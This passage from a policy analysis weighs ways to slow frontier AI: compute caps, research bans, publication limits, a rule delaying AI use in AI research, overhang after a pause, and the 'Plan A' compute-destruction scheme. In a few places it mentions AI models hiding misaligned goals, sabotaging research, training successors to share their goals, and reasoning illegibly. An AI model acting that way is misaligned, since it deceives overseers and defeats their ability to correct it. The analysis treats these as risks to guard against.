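*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 improvements in pre-training. All of them were used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models whose developers described their methods in detail. For each improvement, Barnett added up the training compute of every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. Barnett also estimated the combined speed of the chips used. This matters because some improvements, such as methods for dividing a training run among thousands of processors, take few operations to test but require many chips at once.

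Most of the examples in the table needed very little compute. The last column shows how long one H100 would take to repeat all the experiments, running at the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier.

| Improvement | Purpose | Total FLOP | Chips used, in H100 equivalents | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 6 hours |
| Transformer | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 28 hours |
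| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 | 4 days |
| FlashAttention | Reduces slow transfers to and from memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | 18 days |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's memory needs among chips | Negligible | 50 | Negligible |

Nine of the 36 used almost no operations. Many of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so a short test is enough to check them.

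Barnett then asked how many of these improvements would still have been possible under a compute cap. Limiting each developer to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the improvements, as would limiting total operations to the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

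Losing half of the improvements could still lengthen the delay from a training freeze considerably. Suppose algorithms would otherwise improve threefold each year, and the lost half accounts for half of that progress on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms would then improve by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year, and the freeze in the earlier example would delay the danger level by 8.4 years instead of 4.2. But to get this benefit, a government would have to limit every research group to eight chips. A ceiling on frontier training runs leaves researchers with far more than that.

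Tight caps may become more effective over time. Among algorithmic improvements that used a significant number of operations, the number used grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.1. Hardware performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the median improvement will use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. However, researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more, not because the improvements required it.

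The study could understate or overstate the effect of caps. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and Barnett did not count the earlier research that each improvement built on or later tests at larger scale. The catalogue also omits secret methods at closed companies and everything after pre-training. These omissions make caps look weaker than they might be. But researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small machines, all of which would reduce the effect of caps.

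### Gains that appear only in large runs

Barnett's count also gives every improvement the same weight. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that two changes produced most of the historical gain, and that both produced larger gains in larger training runs. The inventors of one of them, the Transformer, needed only about as much compute as a modern chip provides in a day, but developers got most of the benefit years later by training much bigger models.

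Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort improvements by this property. A compute-independent advance helps about equally at every scale. A compute-dependent one does little or even harm in a small run and helps in a large one. The researchers measure both by their compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs for the same performance

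A gain of 2 means that the new method halves the compute. From published results, they estimate these gains:

| Advance | Type | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 |
| Mixture of experts (only part of the network works on each token) | Dependent | 7 to 11 |
| Sparse attention (each token is compared with only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 |
| Rotary position embeddings (a way to encode word order) | Independent | 1.7 |
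| Layer normalisation (an older relative of RMSNorm) | Independent | 1.7 |

The largest gains all come from compute-dependent improvements. If this pattern holds, a training limit would block the most valuable improvements and allow the smaller ones.

To check the classification, the researchers trained small copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights. In the smaller model, sparse attention had a gain of 0.52, which means it nearly doubled the compute needed. In the larger model, its gain was 0.96, although the paper also lists a lower final loss for sparse attention than for the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together had a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model.

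That last result is the paper's main evidence that progress would continue without more compute. But the combined gain fell to 1.8 in the larger model, so these advances may not be very independent of scale. The larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and the researchers stopped training both long before they stopped improving. They also left out mixture of experts, and no compute-dependent method clearly beat the baseline. The experiment supports the direction of the claim about scale but is weak evidence of how large the effect is at the frontier.

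A limit on training runs is therefore better at stopping developers from using new methods than at stopping researchers from finding them. Anyone who later trains above the limit can still use a method that someone discovered on eight chips.

### Banning research by subject

Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict the research itself. Their draft agreement covers research on better AI chips, on methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, and on methods for spreading training over unmonitored sites. An international body would classify this research as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled research if inspectors could review it. Governments would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it, which would stop a company from splitting a project between countries. Work on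 particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling, would remain legal.

The authors call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. Steady progress would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and sudden jumps are especially worrying because they give little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at threefold a year. An approach quite different from today's neural networks might need so little compute that limits on chips would not affect it.

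Researchers need to be able to tell what a ban covers, but general methods make that hard to define. FlashAttention speeds up a Transformer whether the model reads X-rays or writes software. A biologist who finds a faster way to train a protein model may also have found a faster way to train a chatbot. The draft leaves such cases to the international body, which would answer researchers' questions and revise the definitions. This is probably unavoidable, but researchers would often not know whether a project was legal until they asked.

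Safety research raises the same difficulty. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning helps people supervise the model, but it also shows the developer which errors to train away. The AI Futures Project's compute shares mostly avoid having to separate safety research from capability research by making companies publish their safety research. Alternatively, the group suggests, auditors could estimate how much each project would improve the company's best models. Publication would not help enforce a ban on capability research, because it would spread the methods the ban is supposed to contain.

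### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

There are few enough leading researchers to make some monitoring practical. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 listed contributors to six major models, ranging from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2. They raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. In 2025, David Luan, who then led Amazon's research on general AI, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model.

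Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments could also offer these researchers other work, as several countries did in 1994 when they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Barnett adds in *The Closing Window* that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, though researchers could move to a country that refuses inspections.

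These methods would work best against large projects that resemble today's. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions more have some technical training. A few of them could pursue a different approach to AI on ordinary computers, and intelligence services would have much less to look for.

### Restricting publication and code

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This would mainly slow developers who are catching up. Frontier companies already keep many of their best methods secret and would continue to use them, while universities and smaller developers depend much more on papers like those in Barnett's catalogue.

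The AI Futures Project has instead proposed an international agreement to make all AI research public. A company gains less from a discovery if its rivals can read about it immediately, so it has less reason to pay for the work. Inspectors could also more easily confirm that nobody was hiding a breakthrough. But if the United States did this alone, it would give its methods away, which the group considers less desirable unless Chinese companies would steal them anyway.

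Restricting publication is difficult under American law because the First Amendment protects scientific speech, and courts are particularly hostile to orders that stop someone from publishing. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produces it. In 1979, the government used this law against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether secrecy by default is constitutional.

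The dispute over encryption is a closer parallel to restricting AI code. The government classed encryption software as a munition until 1996 and still controlled its export after that. In 1999, a federal appeals court held, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, that encryption source code was protected speech and that the export rules unlawfully restrained it. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. In *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it added that the government may regulate what code does if the government's interest is strong enough.

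Two other laws allow narrower restrictions. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government bar patent applicants from publishing or even using their inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. But a company can avoid these orders by keeping its method a trade secret. Export law requires American companies to get a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside the United States. Officials could use this rule to control who works on the most sensitive training methods, though this would heavily burden companies that hire from around the world.

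A government would probably be on firmer legal ground restricting experiments, funding and access to chips than banning papers. Physical obstacles would help it less than they did with nuclear secrets. Building a hydrogen bomb took plutonium as well as knowledge of how the bomb works, but a reader who learns a better training method may already have the chips to use it.

### The request to pause cryptography research

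The US government recently tried a much narrower research pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results.

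OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. They announced no pause, and *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that they appeared to be continuing their tests. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had stopped.

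Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, opposes slowing such research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that testing cryptography makes it stronger. The companies cite the essay for the point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The first argument is stronger for cryptography than for AI training. People who learn that a code is weak can replace it, and both companies plan to move their own systems to newer standards by the middle of 2027. There is no similar fix for a method that makes dangerous models cheaper to train. A regulator can only lower the training ceiling and search for smaller clusters. Goldwasser's point about adversaries applies equally to both fields, since anyone can discover a mathematical fact.

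The request had several advantages over a general research ban. It covered one subject and a handful of companies, and the NSA had the expertise to judge their work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two new attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. Within five months, the companies had agreed to keep their methods secret, without a new law. But outsiders still cannot tell whether the research itself stopped, and enforcing a broader ban would require checking this for thousands of people in several countries.

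### When AI systems do the research

Restrictions on people will become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, while leaving research by people unrestricted. The rule would give safety researchers more time with each model before it helped to build the next one, and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. Companies would also tend to release models to the public before using them internally for research, so society would have more time to react.

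To see how the delay grows, suppose that each new generation of AI takes 12 months of research at today's speed and doubles the speed of research as soon as companies are allowed to use it.

| Generation | Month of completion without the rule | Month of completion with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 28.5 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 33 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 36 |

Without the rule, each generation takes half as long as the last, and in theory an unlimited number arrive before month 24. With the rule, research still accelerates, but it can never go faster than nine-month-old assistants allow, and the fifth generation arrives more than a year later. This fits the group's projection that, compared with compute shares, the rule would slow progress more at high capability levels and less at low ones. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself also have less reason to object,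 since they would expect the rule to slow research only slightly.

The length of the wait matters. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a nine-month-old model has about an eighth of the effective compute of the newest one. The share is about half after a 90-day wait, the upper end of Amodei's proposal, and 90 percent after the 14-day wait that Anthropic is testing.

To enforce the rule, auditors inside each company would examine what its models do and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with practice. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Everyday programming could be harder to classify, because an engineer who asks the newest model to fix slow data-processing software may be speeding up the next training run.

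A secret project would ignore the rule, so controlling its research would depend partly on controlling its compute. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so it could hold one of these models.

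It could not run many copies. Suppose that the model has a trillion weights and uses two operations per weight for each token, and that the chips run at a tenth of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The cluster then produces

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 800 tokens a second

If one automated researcher needs 10 tokens a second, 16 H100s could run a team of 80, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s could run a team of 500,000. The speeds are guesses, but the ratio depends only on the number of chips. Both teams would also need chips for experiments. A government that controls the large clusters therefore can't prevent automated research, but it can keep secret efforts thousands of times smaller than the largest legal ones could be.

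To control research in the large clusters, inspectors would have to check what models are doing as well as whether anyone is training one. They might look for forbidden tasks or allow the chips to run only approved models. If small teams of automated researchers were also dangerous, even clusters of a few chips would need monitoring. Barnett thinks this could be prohibitively difficult and that governments would do much better to prevent anyone from training such models. Deleting a model later would not reassure a rival, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

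### What governments can't undo

*The Closing Window* is mainly about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett ranks the possible failures by how hard they would be to reverse. The table lists some of them.

| Failure | Reversibility |
|---|---|
| Developers defeat the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Countries refuse international verification | Reversible |
| Inspectors lose track of existing chips | Difficult |
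| Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Algorithms continue to improve | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

A government can replace a failed research ban with a better one, but people will still know what they learned in the meantime, so any later ceiling on training has to be lower. Barnett also argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act before the evidence is clear.

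A partial ban on research into better algorithms could still slow progress, even though a leaked discovery can't be taken back. Algorithmic progress consists of many discoveries, and a leak usually reveals only one of them. The permanence of leaks may be a reason not to depend on a ban that occasionally fails, but it would be decisive only if one leak gave away everything.

How much this helps depends on whether training compute is limited as well. In the earlier example with threefold algorithmic progress, the waits are:

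| Share of algorithmic progress that continues | Wait if training compute grows fivefold a year | Wait if training compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.7 years | 4.2 years |
| Half | 2.1 years | 8.4 years |
| A fifth | 2.5 years | 21 years |

Stopping half of algorithmic progress adds only about five months if training runs keep growing, but more than four years if they don't. The last row deserves little confidence, because nobody has shown that a government could stop four fifths of the progress for two decades. The middle row is more plausible, especially if a shortage of chips causes some of the slowdown.

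A research ban that only partly works is therefore much more useful alongside a training limit than in place of one. Algorithmic progress is irreversible, which is a reason to prepare such a ban early, but not to rely on it alone. Barnett's current recommendations are consistent with this. None of them restricts research yet, and they include tracking chips, keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips and requiring companies to report their progress in automating research.

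## Planning for rivals who do not join and for the day the limit ends

A limit can fail because a rival never accepted it, or because everyone rushes ahead when it ends. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described both problems in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He argued that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe if it also stopped the production of some kinds of computing hardware. He thought the effect on risk would be ambiguous if the West alone paused large training runs while factories kept making chips.

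Christiano's two reasons were that progress would be faster after the pause because developers would have more hardware (the overhang problem), and that some development would move to countries with laxer rules (the leakage problem). But he thought governments should already be regulating at home, either by requiring better protective measures before larger training runs or by limiting how fast effective compute grows, even if this often led to temporary pauses.

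Some people who fear AI also doubt that a global pause would help much. One reader of the essay forecast that a strong treaty would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe only from about 60 to 50 percent. The reader reasoned that making AI safe might be too hard and that treaties are difficult to enforce. Christiano replied that people would try far harder to make AI safe if safety concerns had halted a $10 trillion industry for years.

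### How big the jump could be

Suppose that governments freeze training compute for three years while factories keep selling chips, and that the compute stock grows 2.3 times a year. At the end, the world has

2.3³ ≈ 12

times as much hardware as when the freeze began. That growth rate is cautious. At last year's rate of 2.6, the stock would be 18 times as large. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, gives an average of 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would make it 36 times as large.

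In the running example, danger begins at 100 times today's effective compute and algorithms improve threefold a year. By the end of the freeze, better algorithms have raised the effective compute of the largest legal run 27-fold. If a developer then uses the same share of the larger stock as before, effective compute jumps from 27 to about 330 times today's level, well past the danger level. Without restrictions, a 12-fold rise would take

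ln 12 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.9 years

or 11 months. After the freeze, it takes one training run, or about three months.

The freeze still delays the danger level by about a year and a half, from 1.7 years to almost 3.3, but people lose about eight months that they would have spent with steadily stronger models. Whether the freeze is worthwhile depends on whether the added time or the lost months would be more useful for safety work. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that opponents of a pause often skip this comparison. A pause adds time directly, and the jump afterwards is a secondary effect, so opponents need to show that the jump is large enough to cancel the gain.

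The jump could be larger than 12-fold. If the first run after the freeze used 20 percent of the stock instead of 2 percent, training compute would rise about 120-fold. Without the freeze, three years of fivefold annual growth would have raised it 125-fold, so the freeze would have almost no lasting effect on the size of training runs. But engineers would probably need extra time to get such a large run working.

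### Reasons to expect a smaller jump

A freeze would reduce demand for the inputs that make a jump possible. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that companies forbidden to train larger models would buy fewer chips, fund less research and hire fewer people. But inference takes about two thirds of AI compute, and a training freeze need not reduce demand for inference. If the freeze eliminated every purchase for training and left the others unchanged, the stock of compute would grow by a factor of about 1.87 a year instead of 2.3. After three years it would be 6.5 times its original size instead of 12 times. Lower demand would roughly halve the overhang in this example, but not eliminate it.

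One reader commenting on the essay gave a much higher estimate. The reader assumed that three generations of chips would let the same budget buy 64 times as much compute and that algorithms would improve as quickly, for a combined factor of 4,096. Both assumptions look too high. At the recent rate, performance per dollar grows by a factor of 3.3 in three years. Developers under a training ceiling would also use most algorithmic improvements as they appeared, so few of those gains would remain when the ceiling was lifted.

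Governments could avoid a sudden jump by raising the ceiling in steps, but this would take longer than it might seem, because the compute stock keeps growing in the meantime. If the ceiling rises fivefold a year, the old pace of training compute, and the stock grows 2.3 times a year, the largest run returns to its old share of the stock after

ln 12 ÷ ln(5 ÷ 2.3) ≈ 3.2 years

A three-year freeze would therefore need a three-year exit. If the ceiling rises more slowly than the stock, the overhang keeps growing. Companies with idle capacity would press for a faster exit, and a government that had lost the will to maintain a freeze might not insist on a gradual exit.

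There is little historical evidence that technologies jump back to trend after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work, but it also led to better jet engines. Once private buyers could get these engines, drivers broke the record repeatedly within two years, though they did not quite return to the earlier trend. A follow-up looked at the great powers' navies between the world wars and found something similar only in the American navy.

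AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for instance, American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed a year later under strict guidelines. Investors and students also leave a field that looks unpromising, and the students may not come back.

This is useful evidence, but AI may be an exception. A reader commenting on AI Impacts points out that the bottleneck in many fields is research on the technology itself, whereas in AI it may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The speed record also suggests that a jump is more likely after a pause if a key input keeps improving in the meantime. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so a pause in racing did not slow the engines' development. Frontier training is a much larger part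 of the market for AI chips, but demand for inference could sustain that market without it.

### How limits on chips and research change the jump

Adding a limit on chip manufacture shrinks the jump directly. The table gives the increase in effective compute when a three-year training freeze ends, if the largest run keeps its share of the stock. In the last column, half of algorithmic progress, on a logarithmic scale, comes from methods that work only in runs larger than the freeze allows. Researchers discover these methods during the freeze but can't benefit from them until it ends.

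| Policy on chips during the freeze | Jump if developers use algorithmic gains as they arrive | Jump if half of the gains need larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 times | 63 times |
| Output held at last year's level | 2.7 times | 14 times |
| Manufacture halted | None | 5 times |

Even if chip manufacture stops, a developer could switch old chips to training on the day the freeze ends, unless chips with a hardwired pause have replaced them.

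The last column shows why unrestricted research on algorithms makes ending the limit riskier. If only training is limited, unused methods and unused chips multiply each other's effect. Even a government that has halted chip manufacture has to decide what to do about methods that researchers have discovered but nobody has tried at scale.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares two ways to make slow progress under an agreement. Governments can let computing power grow while they hold back software, or they can ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. Forethought leans toward starting with the ban because it is easier to reverse. A government can allow more chips later, but owners would strongly resist an order to destroy chips they had already bought.

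Limiting hardware rather than software could make AI development less safe. Developers with plenty of hardware can use large models that write out their reasoning in readable text. With less hardware, they might rely on smaller models that reason in a form people cannot read. New software is also more likely than new hardware to leak to secret projects. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall.

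### A promise to destroy the chips

The most detailed plan for an exit takes the other approach and lets computing power grow. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

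According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries first move about 98.5 percent of all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. Companies then keep training models under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI is roughly as capable as the best human experts, and use these systems to work on making more advanced AI safe.

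The scenario allows development to continue partly because agreements don't last. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, survived barely two years. The group calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the agreement should achieve its purpose before then.

Forethought calculates that computing power in the scenario meanwhile grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes runaway automated research about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, that process would therefore run 5² = 25 times as fast as it would have without the agreement. A collapse in 2040 would make it 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, so a year's progress could take less than a day.

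Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a collapse should return the world roughly to where it was before the deal. The plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction":

- The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them. Its chips also stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted permission.
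- China puts its data centres in Canada, within reach of the United States, and its chips need American permission.
- If either country secretly begins a dangerous project, the other withdraws permission and destroys the data centres.

Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, and by then the project could have finished or copied its models elsewhere. The cheating country could also prepare to defend its data centres.

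Its most serious doubt is whether the other country would carry out the threat. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works when neither side attacks, this plan needs one side to attack when the other cheats. The attacker would expect to lose its own data centres in return. To stop the cheating country from rebuilding, the attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and much of an economy that by then ran on robots.

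China would have another reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation, because doing so would leave it further behind. In the scenario's figures for 2040, China has about half as much computing power as the United States. Both countries keep some older chips in storage that the destruction would not affect, but China's stock is only a tenth of America's. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval, but governments would then have to trust them to attack another country.

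Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that placing data centres where a rival can easily destroy them may cause the crisis it is meant to prevent. A government that expected an attack, or received a false alarm, would have a reason to act first. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because some missiles would survive a first strike. Friedman also finds it unrealistic to treat Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, because they have interests of their own.

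These objections are strong enough that a government should not rely on the threat alone. The AI Futures Project gives its plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo estimates a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. If governments instead limited chip production during the agreement, they would have much less to destroy.

### If China does not join

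In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China by four to eight months in raw capabilities, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese developers make much of their progress by distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A halt would deprive them of new American models and algorithms.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose again that China starts with a seventh of the training compute. If its training compute grows 2.6 times a year and its algorithms improve threefold without American help, it matches the halted frontier after

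ln 7 ÷ ln(2.6 × 3) ≈ 0.95 years

If China's algorithms improved tenfold a year, it would take only seven months. The one-year estimate therefore holds only if Chinese researchers improve algorithms no faster than the standard rate once they have nobody to copy.

The United States could not pause for the whole year and stay ahead. A new frontier run takes about three months in the earlier example, so American companies would have to resume training after about nine months. The government would also need good intelligence on Chinese progress to know when to let them resume. The AI Futures Project accepts that a pause by one country gains at most a year or so, compared with years or even decades under an international agreement.

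A pause may reduce the American lead less than it seems, because of the risk of theft. American companies can't yet protect their models against a determined state, so if they race ahead, China might steal a superhuman model almost as soon as they build it. If they slowed down and improved their security first, the American lead in usable capability could even grow. This is true only if companies work on security during the pause and make progress quickly.

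People who oppose giving up any lead emphasise the stakes. Forethought thinks a decisive Chinese advantage would probably lead to a single global dictator. It raises this concern about *Plan A*, which helps China nearly catch up in chips and requires companies to publish their algorithms. Forethought does not consider this enough reason to reject the plan, because it expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the chance of Chinese dominance.

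A smaller lead could also make American developers less careful. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that if China were close behind, the United States would have to proceed with fewer safeguards. Another replied that China has more reason to accept a deal now, while it is behind, than it will in two years.

Both readers treat the lead as a limited resource, so a government has to decide when to use it. It could wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers would have the most capable models to study, but officials might change their minds or recognise the moment too late. The AI Futures Project is confident that a strong slowdown should begin by the time AI can replace all of a company's software engineers, but its members disagree about starting one today. Because of the risks of waiting, the group recommends trying moderate limits now, which would use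 up little of the lead and give auditors practice.

AI development could also move to other countries. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in 2023, expected illegal developers to rent computing power abroad and the least cautious researchers to take jobs there, where governments would court them with money and lenient rules. However, countries other than the United States and China have together received less than a fifth of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and few of them could quickly host a frontier project. Export rules that restrict remote use of American chips could limit such moves further.

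### Would safety research suffer?

Belrose's main objection is that a pause would make safety research worse. Engineers rarely get complex systems right the first time, so they need to watch a system fail, correct it and try again. A pause would confine safety researchers to existing models, and Belrose thought GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, was already fairly well aligned. Belrose also argued that before large language models, safety researchers had produced mostly theory, much of which turned out to be irrelevant or misleading.

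The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that alignment was in worse shape than Belrose believed, but it also gave researchers a kind of failure they could not have studied in GPT-4. Belrose's objection is therefore strongest against an early pause and weaker against one that leaves researchers with very capable models to study. *Plan A* accepts much of Belrose's point, since it delays its main pause until AI can do expert safety research.

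Kokotajlo doubts that trial and error is enough. A capable model with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so researchers would see no failure to correct. Developers might also have to stop several times and retrain a model with a different design. He thinks this would take more than a few months, and probably more than a decade for people working without expert-level AI.

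Belrose also worried that government officials implementing a pause might require permission for safety experiments that could make models more capable, and delay them as drug regulators delay medical research. A rule that restricts only large training runs would avoid most of this burden, but a ban on algorithmic research would not. The AI Futures Project's minimum for safety research would replace most of these approvals with a requirement to publish.

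### A pause that lasts too long

Matthew Barnett, who is not the Barnett of MIRI cited earlier, thinks a pause might never end. In 2023, he gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. If ending a pause required developers to prove that a model was not hiding its intentions, he doubted they could do so within decades. Temporary halts have led to longer restrictions before. Germany's three-month suspension of part of its nuclear power industry after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a permanent phase-out, and the nuclear powers' informal halt to testing in 1958 led to a treaty ban in 1963.

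Barnett also argues that a very long pause would become oppressive. Any country that broke it might grow enormously rich, and governments have failed to eliminate even tax havens, where the temptation is much smaller. As chips and algorithms improved, a dangerous training run would need less equipment, so enforcement might come to require a world government that monitored ordinary people's computers and suppressed research. He adds that people would wait longer for AI to make them wealthier and cure their diseases. He would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence fell far short of that.

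Critics reply that states would abandon a pause long before they agreed to a world dictatorship. Treaties usually fail because countries refuse to sign them or cheat. Governments have banned human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals without becoming tyrannical. Voters who support limits on giant data centres probably wouldn't support inspections of their laptops.

This reply is convincing for a pause of a few years. For longer pauses, it mostly replaces one failure with another, because a pause eventually stops working if governments refuse intrusive enforcement. In the earlier calculations, threefold algorithmic progress meant that after ten years a dangerous run needed only about 820 H100s for a month. A government could search for clusters of that size without monitoring ordinary households, but that might no longer be true a few years later.

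Barnett's concern that a pause could become permanent also conflicts with the standard overhang argument. The largest jump requires governments to lift a ban suddenly and completely, and the history that makes this unlikely also makes a lasting ban more plausible. Both dangers can still occur if governments prolong a pause because they fear the jump, then lose control of the pause after the overhang has grown for many years.

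### Which limits face which objections

| Objection | Training limit | Chip limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unused chips cause a jump | Applies fully, and grows each year | Mostly removed, though owners can switch existing chips to training |
| Unused algorithms cause a jump | Applies | Applies, but scarce chips slow the research |
| Development moves abroad | Applies at once, because rivals can keep buying chips | Weaker at first, because rivals use the same suppliers, but stronger as they build their own factories |
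| A rival takes the lead | Applies within about a year if China stays out | Depends on whether China can replace the lost supply |
| Safety research suffers | Applies to work that needs new frontier models | Applies to work that needs many chips |
| Enforcement becomes permanent or oppressive | Applies increasingly as the ceiling falls | Weaker while only a few factories need inspection |

A rival that refuses to join would take longer to catch up under a limit on chip production than under a limit on training. If the countries that supply Nvidia halted production and China refused to, China would need many years at Huawei's present output to build a stock of chips as large as America's. If China refused to join a training limit, its developers could match the most advanced halted American models within about a year, using chips they could already get.

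## Counting the economic costs

Companies are spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI data centres and equipment, according to Epoch AI. That is about 3 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), but a restriction that stopped all of this spending would not cost society $1 trillion. Construction workers could build something else, and chip factories could make phone processors. The real cost has two parts:

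cost = adjustment losses + net benefits lost

Adjustment losses arise because workers and equipment stand idle until someone finds another use for them. Lost net benefits are what people would have gained from the models or chips that don't get made, minus the cost of making them.

Four American companies account for most of the spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, with Amazon the largest at $220 billion. The stock-market article *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) lists another $243 billion from Oracle, SpaceX and two smaller cloud companies. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI.

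### How much the US economy depends on the spending

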